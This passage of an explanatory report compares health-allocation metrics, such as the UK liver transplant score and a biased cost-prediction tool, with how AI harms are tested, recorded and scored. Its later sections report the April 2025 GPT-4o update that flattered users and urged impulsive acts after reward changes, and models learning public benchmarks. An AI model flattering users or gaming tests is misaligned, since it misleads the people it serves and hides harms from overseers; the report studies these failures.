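where $S_1(t)$ is the predicted chance that the patient will be alive $t$ years from now with this liver, and $S_0(t)$ is the chance without a transplant. The program predicts both from 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

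The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm counts survival only up to five years. The developers chose this limit because they had five years of data, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The limit can reverse the ranking of patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 13 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 32 more years and the older patient 12, but the algorithm would count only 2 years for the younger patient and 4 for the older.

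| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 |
| No limit | 32 | 12 |

A transplant would give the younger patient 20 more years than it would give the older one, but the score ranks the older patient first. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order. In this example, the limit would have to exceed 15 years for the younger patient to rank first.

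Records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh show a similar pattern. Patients aged 25 to 49 were as ill as patients aged 60 or over by the UK's standard blood-test score for liver disease, with a median of 56 in both groups, but their Transplant Benefit Scores were very different.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
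| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row. The second row is almost the same for everyone because most patients of any age survive five years after a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant, although its designers promoted it as a way to account for survival afterward. The age gap therefore has two causes. The model predicts that older patients will die sooner, and the limit excludes the decades of extra life that would otherwise count in a young patient's favor.

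#### The dispute over age

A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit ignored how many more years a young person loses by dying. The issue got little public attention until November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out about the score by accident. Narayanan and colleagues recount that health officials told Meredith she would not understand how the score worked, and that she had no way to appeal.

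Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. That is probably too strong. In the Edinburgh data, many younger patients could reach a score that made an offer likely, but only when their disease was highly urgent, with a blood-test score above 60. Some older patients could reach it with a blood-test score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the waiting list. Patients with sudden liver failure are also on a separate list that takes priority over everyone else.

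The score has a reasonable defense. If a 65-year-old will probably die within nine months and an equally ill 35-year-old will probably live for more than two years, offering the next liver to the older patient may save a life, and the younger patient can receive a later liver. But waiting is itself harmful, and BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The defense also assumes accurate predictions, which come from short and possibly biased waiting-list records.

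The program predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so for most of its first three years it rarely offered livers to patients with cancer. The designers had fitted separate models to the two groups, using different data, and neither model looked wrong by itself. The mistake became obvious only when researchers changed a simulated patient from "no cancer" to "cancer" and the predicted survival went up. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

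The scheme's overall effect on deaths is less clear than either side suggests. Deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers a longer period. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied from year to year between 6% and 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The COVID-19 pandemic fell in the middle of this period, and the score was introduced at the same time as the switch from regional to national lists, so the figures cannot show how much the score itself contributed.

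#### The review of 2025

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a formal review, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (March 2025) invited patients to contribute. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for a peer review of the algorithm, a review of how it weights age, and consideration of patients' quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose before age 40. Its members describe their time on the waiting list as "years lost", but the score does not count those years if the patient survives.

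The reviewers agreed with much of this in their draft, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 reply. They recommended that a new scheme rank patients by need, define need as more than the risk of death, and not use age as an unadjusted variable. They also called for an appeals process and a public calculator. They acknowledged that nobody has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

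NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (December 2025) announced that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin. Patients have some reason to be impatient, because PSC Support reports that adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. The policy in force from October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score, which includes age as an input.

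If older patients with the same blood tests really do die sooner, removing age from the calculation will probably mean more deaths on the waiting list. Counting all future years would favor the young much more strongly, perhaps more than the public would accept. The scheme's two official aims, more years of life and fewer deaths on the list, favor different patients. The five-year limit settled this conflict mostly in favor of fewer deaths, without anyone having to state that choice.

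### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra nurses, appointments and help with medication. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who most need the help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such widely used product at a large hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for the program.

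The score predicted how much the patient's health care would cost in the coming year. Cost is an attractive proxy for illness because sick people cost more and insurers already hold the data, but it also depends on how much care people get. American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would therefore still underestimate how ill Black patients are.

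The software predicted cost well for both Black and White patients and did not use race as an input. But at the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer cutoff to measure the effect on enrollment. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with the sickest Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

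The 46.5% figure is an estimate of how large the gap was, and no health system has reported closing it completely. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same data to compare targets. When the algorithm predicted cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top group were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. Changing the target nearly doubled the share, but it was still well below 46.5%.

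The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which journalists identified as Optum, a UnitedHealth Group company. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess chronic illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. In October 2019, New York State regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the product unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. A 2024 federal rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools, starting in May 2025. Neither step prohibits developers from predicting cost, and patients usually cannot find out which target a commercial tool uses.

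Narayanan and colleagues conclude from cases like this that people who worry about a biased algorithm tend to ask whether its inputs include race or age, when they would often learn more by asking what it predicts. The same lesson applies to the liver score.

### Do burden figures steer whole health systems?

*Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, by Abdi and colleagues, argues that disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and coverage indicators, such as the share of children vaccinated, lead governments in poorer countries to fund what donors can count and neglect the rest. Governments do not usually feed DALY figures from the Global Burden of Disease study into a program that divides up the budget, but the paper argues that the figures have a similar effect.

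Abdi and colleagues' best evidence concerns payment by results, in which programs release money when clinics or ministries reach set targets. More than 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have such programs. Abdi and colleagues argue that this penalizes countries at war twice, because they have the greatest need and the least ability to produce the required data. In Mozambique, a rapid expansion of HIV programs drew scarce health workers away from primary care, which harmed maternal and child health in ways the programs' own indicators did not capture. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this kind of competition for resources causes goods left out of the objective to decline.

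The data behind the targets can also be very poor. Abdi and colleagues cite a Nigerian comparison of two sets of maternal health records that agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Estimates of child deaths from the WHO and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation have differed by 15% to 20% in several regions. Both organizations publish uncertainty ranges, but ministers often receive the figures without them.

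Other parts of the argument are weaker. Abdi and colleagues blame India's shortage of oxygen and hospital beds during the COVID-19 pandemic on decades of programs aimed at single diseases. Those programs may have weakened general care, but countries with quite different health systems also ran out of beds. In the Mozambique case, DALY calculations helped justify spending on HIV, but so did the number of people dying of AIDS and a worldwide campaign for treatment.

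If DALYs controlled spending, mental illness would receive much more than the tiny share of international health aid that Vigo and colleagues reported. Abdi and colleagues list mental health among the conditions that DALYs put at a disadvantage, but they also credit burden figures with drawing attention to mental illness, which death statistics had hidden. The second claim has better support. Abdi and colleagues also accept that vaccination, HIV treatment and maternity care save many lives and that health systems should keep measuring who receives them.

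On this evidence, coverage targets probably influence health systems more than DALYs do, because funding depends directly on them. Advocates can use DALY figures in their arguments, but officials are free to ignore them. A clinic has to take a vaccination target seriously if it loses its funding for missing it.

The critique also raises a concern about who checks the numbers. The Gates Foundation gave the institute $105 million in 2007 and another $279 million in 2017, and it uses DALY-based evidence to choose and evaluate its grants. Other funders therefore have a good reason to pay for independent estimates, although the foundation's dual role does not make the figures wrong.

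### Rankings that change between editions

A rule based on a ranking also needs that ranking to be stable. In *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and DALYs*, Zavalis, Pezzullo and Ioannidis compared the estimates that successive editions of the GBD reported between 2010 and 2023 for risk factors such as poor diet and lack of exercise. For each risk factor, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest estimates by the average. The median result for DALYs was 0.7, so if a typical risk factor averaged 10 million DALYs, its highest and lowest estimates would be 7 million apart.

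Some of that could be real change, because people's diets changed between 2010 and 2023. A stricter test compares different editions' estimates for the same year, which should agree. The median gap was still 0.4 for DALYs and 0.5 for deaths. Estimates for foods were particularly unstable. For red meat, sugary drinks, fruit, vegetables and omega-3 fats from seafood, between 70% and 96% of the 2021 edition's estimates fell outside the 2019 edition's 95% uncertainty ranges, which means those ranges were much too narrow.

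The next revision, in the 2023 edition, changed less. Only trans fats had more than half of their estimates outside the previous ranges. Revisions can also be improvements, and a study that ignored new evidence would be worse. The results apply to risk factors, for which researchers must estimate how much disease each one causes, so they do not show that the ranking of diseases is equally unstable.

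For about half of the estimates, the standard deviation between editions was more than 20% of the average. Suppose one risk factor truly causes 10 million DALYs and another 8 million, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20%. The estimates will then put the two in the wrong order about 22% of the time. When that happens, a ministry that funds only the top item would spend its whole budget on the smaller problem, and might reverse itself when the next edition came out. If it divided the money in proportion to the estimates instead, the same errors would leave most of the budget where it was. Small errors matter most under rules with a sharp cutoff, such as Oregon's funding line or the choice of which patient receives a liver.

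### Allocation without an explicit measure

All of these health systems had to ration care somehow. Before Oregon ranked treatments, it rationed care by excluding poor people from Medicaid, which produced no list for people to criticize. Before 2018, a British patient's chance of getting a liver depended partly on where the patient lived and on local doctors' judgment. Narayanan and colleagues note that such decisions used to involve little formal reasoning or accountability, and that writing the criteria down lets people argue about them.

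An explicit rule is also much easier to test. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, built a web application that calculates the Transplant Benefit Score, and Meredith used it to see how strongly age affected the result. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare thousands of patients with the same score because the software had recorded each patient's score. Nobody can rerun a surgeon's decision from 2010 with the patient's age changed, so bias in the older system may have been just as large but gone unrecorded.

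But whether something can be calculated also influences whether it goes into the rule. Trivedi reported that younger patients found the liver score particularly unfair because many of them were born with their disease, whereas older patients' disease more often came from drinking. To account for this, a committee would have to decide how many days to deduct for alcohol, and few committees would want to. Narayanan and colleagues argue that life-years are chosen over such considerations partly because they are easy to add up, even though the public never agreed that they are what matters.

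Doctors' discretion can correct some of a formula's mistakes. The UK score does not apply to livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. About 1,700 transplants used these livers in the scheme's first 90 months, and transplant centers choose who receives them. PSC Support calls this discretion a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can use it to help patients whom the score puts at a disadvantage. Centers could also use it to favor patients for worse reasons, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. PSC Support wants centers to keep their discretion until a revised score has proved fair, and it wants every patient to be able to see and challenge their score.

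## Which AI harms have tests, records and severity scores

Outsiders found the faults in the liver score and the cost-prediction software by checking the single number each system produced for one kind of decision. A chatbot that answers questions about medicine, homework and grief produces no such number. To learn what harm it does, researchers have to test it before release or collect reports afterward, and they have done far more of both for some harms than for others.

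### 791 measures, mostly of four principles

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects measures that computer scientists had proposed for judging whether AI systems follow ethical principles. The team searched two large libraries of computing papers for work published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed citations, and asked three experts for additions. Screening left 257 papers containing 791 measures. For each measure, the team recorded the ethical principle behind it, the part of the system it applies to and the kind of harm it might help detect.

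| Principle | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 14.2% |
| Trust | 10.6% |
| Seven others, including dignity, autonomy and sustainability | about 10% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some measures serve two principles. The first four cover about 90% of the total.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Researchers can often calculate a fairness measure from a dataset and a model's outputs, for example by comparing the model's loan approval rates for men and women. About 88% of the fairness measures examine only the model or its output. Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy involves studying people as they use the system, which takes more time and money. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier research in which convenience, precedent and the available tools often determined what developers measured.

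The number of measures for a harm is only a rough guide to how much attention it gets. Fairness may have hundreds partly because researchers disagree about what it means, whereas a few good meters are enough to measure electricity use.

The review found 205 measures of harm to society as a whole, but all of them concern either environmental damage or people's inability to understand how a system works, so none covers cultural, economic or political harm. Another 231 measures concern harm to individuals and their relationships, but none covers violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking.

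Most measures also fall far short of measuring the harm itself. One counts how often a model completes a sentence with offensive language, but it can't show whether anyone was hurt. Doctors have decades of data on how cholesterol relates to heart attacks, but Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one part of an AI system to a harm a user experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit standard for judging the result.

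### Benchmarks and the EU's four risks

The papers in that review mostly predate today's chatbots, which developers usually compare on benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess four "systemic" risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six public benchmarks cover these risks. They used a language model to label each of the 194,955 questions with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, then grouped the labels under the four risks. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels.

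| Risk in the EU code | Share of questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

The 88.2% for manipulation, the highest coverage in the table, is misleading. It comes almost entirely from questions that the team classed as tests of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) or of bias. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, so a model that picks the wrong answer about anatomy counts as showing a tendency relevant to manipulation. Only 0.3% of the questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone.

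The study also left out the tests that AI companies run on dangerous capabilities and excluded coding benchmarks. It shows that developers can't rely on these six benchmarks to comply with the code, but not that the four risks go untested. Dedicated tests exist, although the JRC, the European Commission's research center, describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development.

### What developers track and what they report

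The leading laboratories use their own safety frameworks to choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The 2023 version also tracked persuasion, but the revision left it to the company's usage rules and other checks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which already covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic's policy in 2025 set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research, but not for cyberattacks.

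OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger help explain the pattern. The danger must be measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual loss of skill among millions of office workers would probably fail at least one of these conditions. Leaving it out is reasonable for a framework about catastrophes, just as it is reasonable for a health measure to leave out lost income, but somebody else then has to look for slower harms.

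Developers' public reports suggest this often doesn't happen. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers published with model releases and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each on seven kinds of social impact, from 0 (no detail) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

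The comparison favors outsiders. The team found outsiders' work by searching for evaluations of each impact, so an outsider who ignored an impact usually didn't get a zero for it. But the developers' scores are low even without the comparison. Only 8% of their reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, because only the developers know whom they hired and on what terms.

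Environmental reporting shows that developers can report less on a harm even when they know how to measure it. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Both averages cover only a few models, but the decline also appears within individual companies. "The environment has become a touchy subject," one developer told the researchers. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Offensive content, which can quickly embarrass a company, received the most consistent attention.

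Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who test language models for harms such as demeaning stereotypes. At most two of them used any given public test, mainly because the tests seemed invalid or did not suit their products. Some also said they gave low priority to measuring a harm if they could not see how to fix it. That is sensible for an engineer with limited time, but if every engineer does the same, nobody will have the data to tell whether a proposed fix works.

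### Testing for a cyberattack and for a lost skill

Cyberattacks may have the most precise test of any AI harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated computer networks. Each run has a clear result, because the model either takes over the network or fails, and the institute can repeat the test with each new model. The test measures only what a model can do, and actual damage will depend on who can use the model and how well companies defend themselves.

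Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI assistant makes junior accountants worse at spotting errors on their own. It would have to give the assistant to only some of the accountants, wait perhaps a year, and then test everyone without it. If the average score fell from 80 to 78, and individual scores typically varied by about 10 points, the team would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The developer would probably have replaced the model before the team had a result.

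Dependence is harder still to measure, because researchers would first have to agree on what it looks like. Usage data would not distinguish someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening because she enjoys it from someone who does so because he can no longer face his friends. Researchers can more quickly measure how often people accept an AI system's suggestions, but accepting a suggestion is a mistake only when the suggestion is bad. None of the papers that Rismani and colleagues reviewed discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring.

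A company deciding between two versions of a model next week could therefore have cyber test results for both, but no evidence about lost skills for either. If it chooses the version with the lower measured risk, the effect on skills can't influence the decision.

### How incident databases work

Incident databases can in principle record any harm, including those nobody thought to test for. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known ones. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles, and on human editors, who decide what counts as an incident. It had 1,460 incidents when the paper was written, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions.

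The other database belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Its software takes clusters of news articles about AI from a commercial service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and everything else. The database had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles within a moving four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after a death may enter the database as a new incident.

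Both databases have the weakness of the war death counts that rely on news reports, which is that they miss whatever nobody reports. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and its entry in a database:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognizes that an AI system caused it.
3. A record of it survives.
4. Someone with access to the record reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
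6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The chances of passing these steps multiply, so a harm with a 90% chance at each step has a 53% chance of reaching the database. At 50% per step, the chance is 1.6%.

A fatal crash involving a driverless car will pass most of them easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such a crash with a credit-scoring model that penalizes everyone in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. Each applicant knows only that a bank rejected them. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

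Some harms are not discrete events. According to MIT's *Harm Severity*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which scores the severity of reports in the AI Incident Database, has given only one incident more than the minimum score for direct environmental damage. That count is a poor measure of AI's environmental harm because it leaves out continuous sources, such as the power a data center draws all year.

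Compulsory reporting fills few of these gaps. California's law applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. It doesn't require the reports to be published. The EU's rules are broader, but reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them.

### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents $N$ is roughly

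$$N = q\,E\,h$$

where $E$ is exposure, meaning how often people use the systems in a way that could cause the harm. The rate of harm per use is $h$, and $q$ is the share of harms that get recorded. If use triples, press interest doubles $q$, and better safeguards halve $h$, the count still triples. A newspaper could accurately report three times as many incidents from systems that had become twice as safe.

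Epidemiologists divide cases by the population at risk to calculate a rate, but AI companies rarely publish how many people use a product for a given purpose. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations between Americans and chatbots about suicide or self-harm ended with the chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD database | 8 | 77 |
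| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose almost tenfold, but most were duplicates or general articles about the problem. By the estimates in the lower rows, chatbots responded badly in a smaller share of conversations, while the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. Engineers need the rate to check whether new safeguards work, but a health service planning crisis care needs the total.

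The estimates are fragile because they extend OpenAI's figures on distressed users to every company's chatbots. They also apply the share OpenAI reported in October 2025 to both years, so estimated exposure tripled only because the number of users did. The rates of bad responses come from conversations OpenAI chose because they were difficult, so the totals in the table are probably too high. An average across all users could also hide a worse trend among teenagers or on companion apps. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that the harm rate fell while exposure grew, and a 32% probability that the trend is too uncertain to classify.

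AI-assisted cyberattacks could not be classified, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and victims rarely report failed attacks. As a result, these attacks have no usable real-world rate, even though the laboratory test for them is excellent.

### Putting harms on one scale

The MIT tracker counts AI incidents and estimates how severe they are. It now covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports on each incident and scores it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights.

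*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a closely related scale and defined each score. A 5 for physical harm means more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. A 5 for financial loss means economic collapse, with losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A 5 for privacy means total surveillance or a global loss of privacy, and a 5 for democratic norms means global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

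Each column makes sense by itself, but MIT's website also lets users sort incidents by their highest score on any type of harm, which treats a 5 in one column as equal to a 5 in another. On the experts' scale, a million deaths would then rank the same as a $100 billion loss, which works out to $100,000 per death.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts techniques from nuclear power and aerospace into a risk-assessment method for AI developers. Assessors estimate how likely and how severe each possible harm is, using a severity table that openly matches levels of death with levels of financial damage. The implied value of a life changes from one level to the next.

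| Harms at the same level | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|
| Experts' scale, highest level: 1 million deaths and $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Risk-assessment table, lowest level: 1 death and $10 million | $10 million |
| Risk-assessment table, highest level: 500 million deaths and $400 trillion | $800,000 |

These figures use the lower end of each level, and nobody intended them as prices. Wisakanto and colleagues want estimates in broad bands because precise ones would be spurious. The value at the top may be lower because the world does not contain enough wealth to match 500 million deaths at $10 million each. But software that ranked risks by level would apply these exchange rates anyway. The panels and surveys behind disability weights had many faults, but the people who took part compared one harm with another, whereas here the comparison follows from where someone set the boundaries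 between levels.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 set of proposals for limits on AI risk, notes that people might tolerate quite different risks if they measured damage to quality of life instead of lives lost.

Scores from 1 to 5 also can't meaningfully be added, because five negligible harms would total 5, the same as one catastrophe. Because the top level has no ceiling, a disaster that killed two million people and one that killed everybody would both get a 5. A system that minimized the score would have no reason to prevent the second disaster if the first would still happen.

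### How far raters agree

Two people applying the same scale often give different scores. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read reports on ten incidents and scored all ten types of harm. The test measured their agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

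Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which the first reviewer gave score $i$ and the second gave score $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce. A gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reviewers reached 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair".

Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for scoring thousands of reports cheaply, but the reviewers had agreed little with each other on severity. Their agreement score of 0.31 is also uncertain because it comes from only two reviewers and ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study.

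Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity scores are often arbitrary, so a method should assume only that level 4 is worse than level 3, not how much worse. They took incidents from a public repository where annotators had labeled the harms, ranked the harms by severity, and calculated how concentrated each category was across the levels. Their measure adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention. The ranking of categories remained stable when they changed the severity order or added errors to the labels.

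This avoids false precision but still makes some assumptions about the distance between levels. Vei and colleagues compare their measure with an older one, the Criticality Index, which averages ranks, and report that on ordered data each is a linear transformation of the other. Averaging ranks treats every step between levels as equal, so a category with three incidents at levels 1, 1 and 4 has the same average as one with three incidents at level 2, even if level 4 means deaths and level 2 means a day's inconvenience. The order of the levels also doesn't determine how many level 2 incidents would be as bad as one at level 4, and a system that has to trade one against the other needs that number.

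### Where the comparison with the GBD breaks down

The GBD also has gaps in its list, undercounting and arbitrary weights, but it has some protections that AI incident records lack. It estimates cases for a known population, so it can report rates. It assigns each death to one cause, whereas several entries in the OECD database can describe the same suicide. It also uses estimates to fill the gaps between surveys, while an incident database leaves its gaps blank.

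The GBD can also add up small harms. Suppose chatbots gave five million people a mild anxiety disorder for a year, at an illustrative disability weight of 0.02. That would come to 100,000 DALYs, the same as 2,000 deaths that each occurred 50 years early. If neither the patients nor their doctors connected the illness with a chatbot, an incident database would have no record of these cases.

Another problem with AI tests is that a developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident. The GBD has no real equivalent of this problem, because a virus does not change when epidemiologists publish a way to count it. Prandi and colleagues note that GPT-4's training data included material from two well-known mathematics benchmarks. Half of the practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed were uncomfortable using public datasets and benchmarks for this reason. Developers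 seldom disclose their training data, so an outsider who sees a model do well on a published test for stereotypes often can't tell whether the model has stopped producing stereotypes or has only learned the test.

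## What changes when a harm enters an AI training target

Besides publishing a model's score on a test for a harm, a developer can use the test to help decide which version of the model to release, or to grade the model's answers during training. Either use may reduce the harm itself, or only the form of it that the test detects.

### How ratings and graders shape a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, graders score them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A grader may be a program that checks a sum, a model that predicts which answers people prefer, or a language model that applies written instructions. Developers usually combine several. In simplified form, the reward for an answer $y$ is

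$$R(y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(y)$$

where $r_k(y)$ is the score from grader $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A harm influences this stage only if some grader gives lower scores to answers that cause it, and if that grader has enough weight to matter.

Tests before release have a weaker influence. They don't change the model directly, but a developer who keeps only the versions that pass is still selecting for whatever the tests measure.

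### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the sycophancy problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

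Each change had looked beneficial individually, but they could still go wrong in combination. As a made-up example, suppose the main grader scores an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the total by 0.12 points toward flattery. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.08 points higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 points higher, and training starts to favor it.

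| Concern | What OpenAI checked before release |
|---|---|
| Math, coding and general usefulness | Standard test sets |
| Whether users like the model | A trial with a small number of users |
| Help for malicious users, and answers about suicide or health | Safety tests |
| Flattery | No specific test, though some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Emotional reliance | Research projects that were not yet part of the release process |

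The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward signal, it measured roughly whether people liked the answers. OpenAI released the update based on the trial results, despite the testers' doubts, and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over such problems even when the only evidence was a proxy or a tester's judgment. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, the next main model, was meaningfully less sycophantic.

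A test can miss subtler flattery, however. A model might learn to correct users who get a fact wrong, which is easy to grade, and still praise a bad business plan. Researchers could check for this by asking people some months after they took a chatbot's advice whether they regretted it, since a thumbs-up given within seconds of the answer can't show later regret.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

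On social media, asking people what they like may work better than watching what they do, although asking worked badly for ChatGPT. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The engagement ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

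The researchers then explored a ranking based on users' stated preferences. It contained less angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have favored posts that agreed with the user's views. Thumbs-up ratings have a similar problem, since people tend to approve of responses that agree with them.

So the new measure would probably reduce the hostility people see, but it might also narrow what they read. To learn whether it also reduces hostility between people, researchers would need to randomly assign users to the two rankings and track their attitudes, in an experiment like the one on Bluesky.

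### Psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

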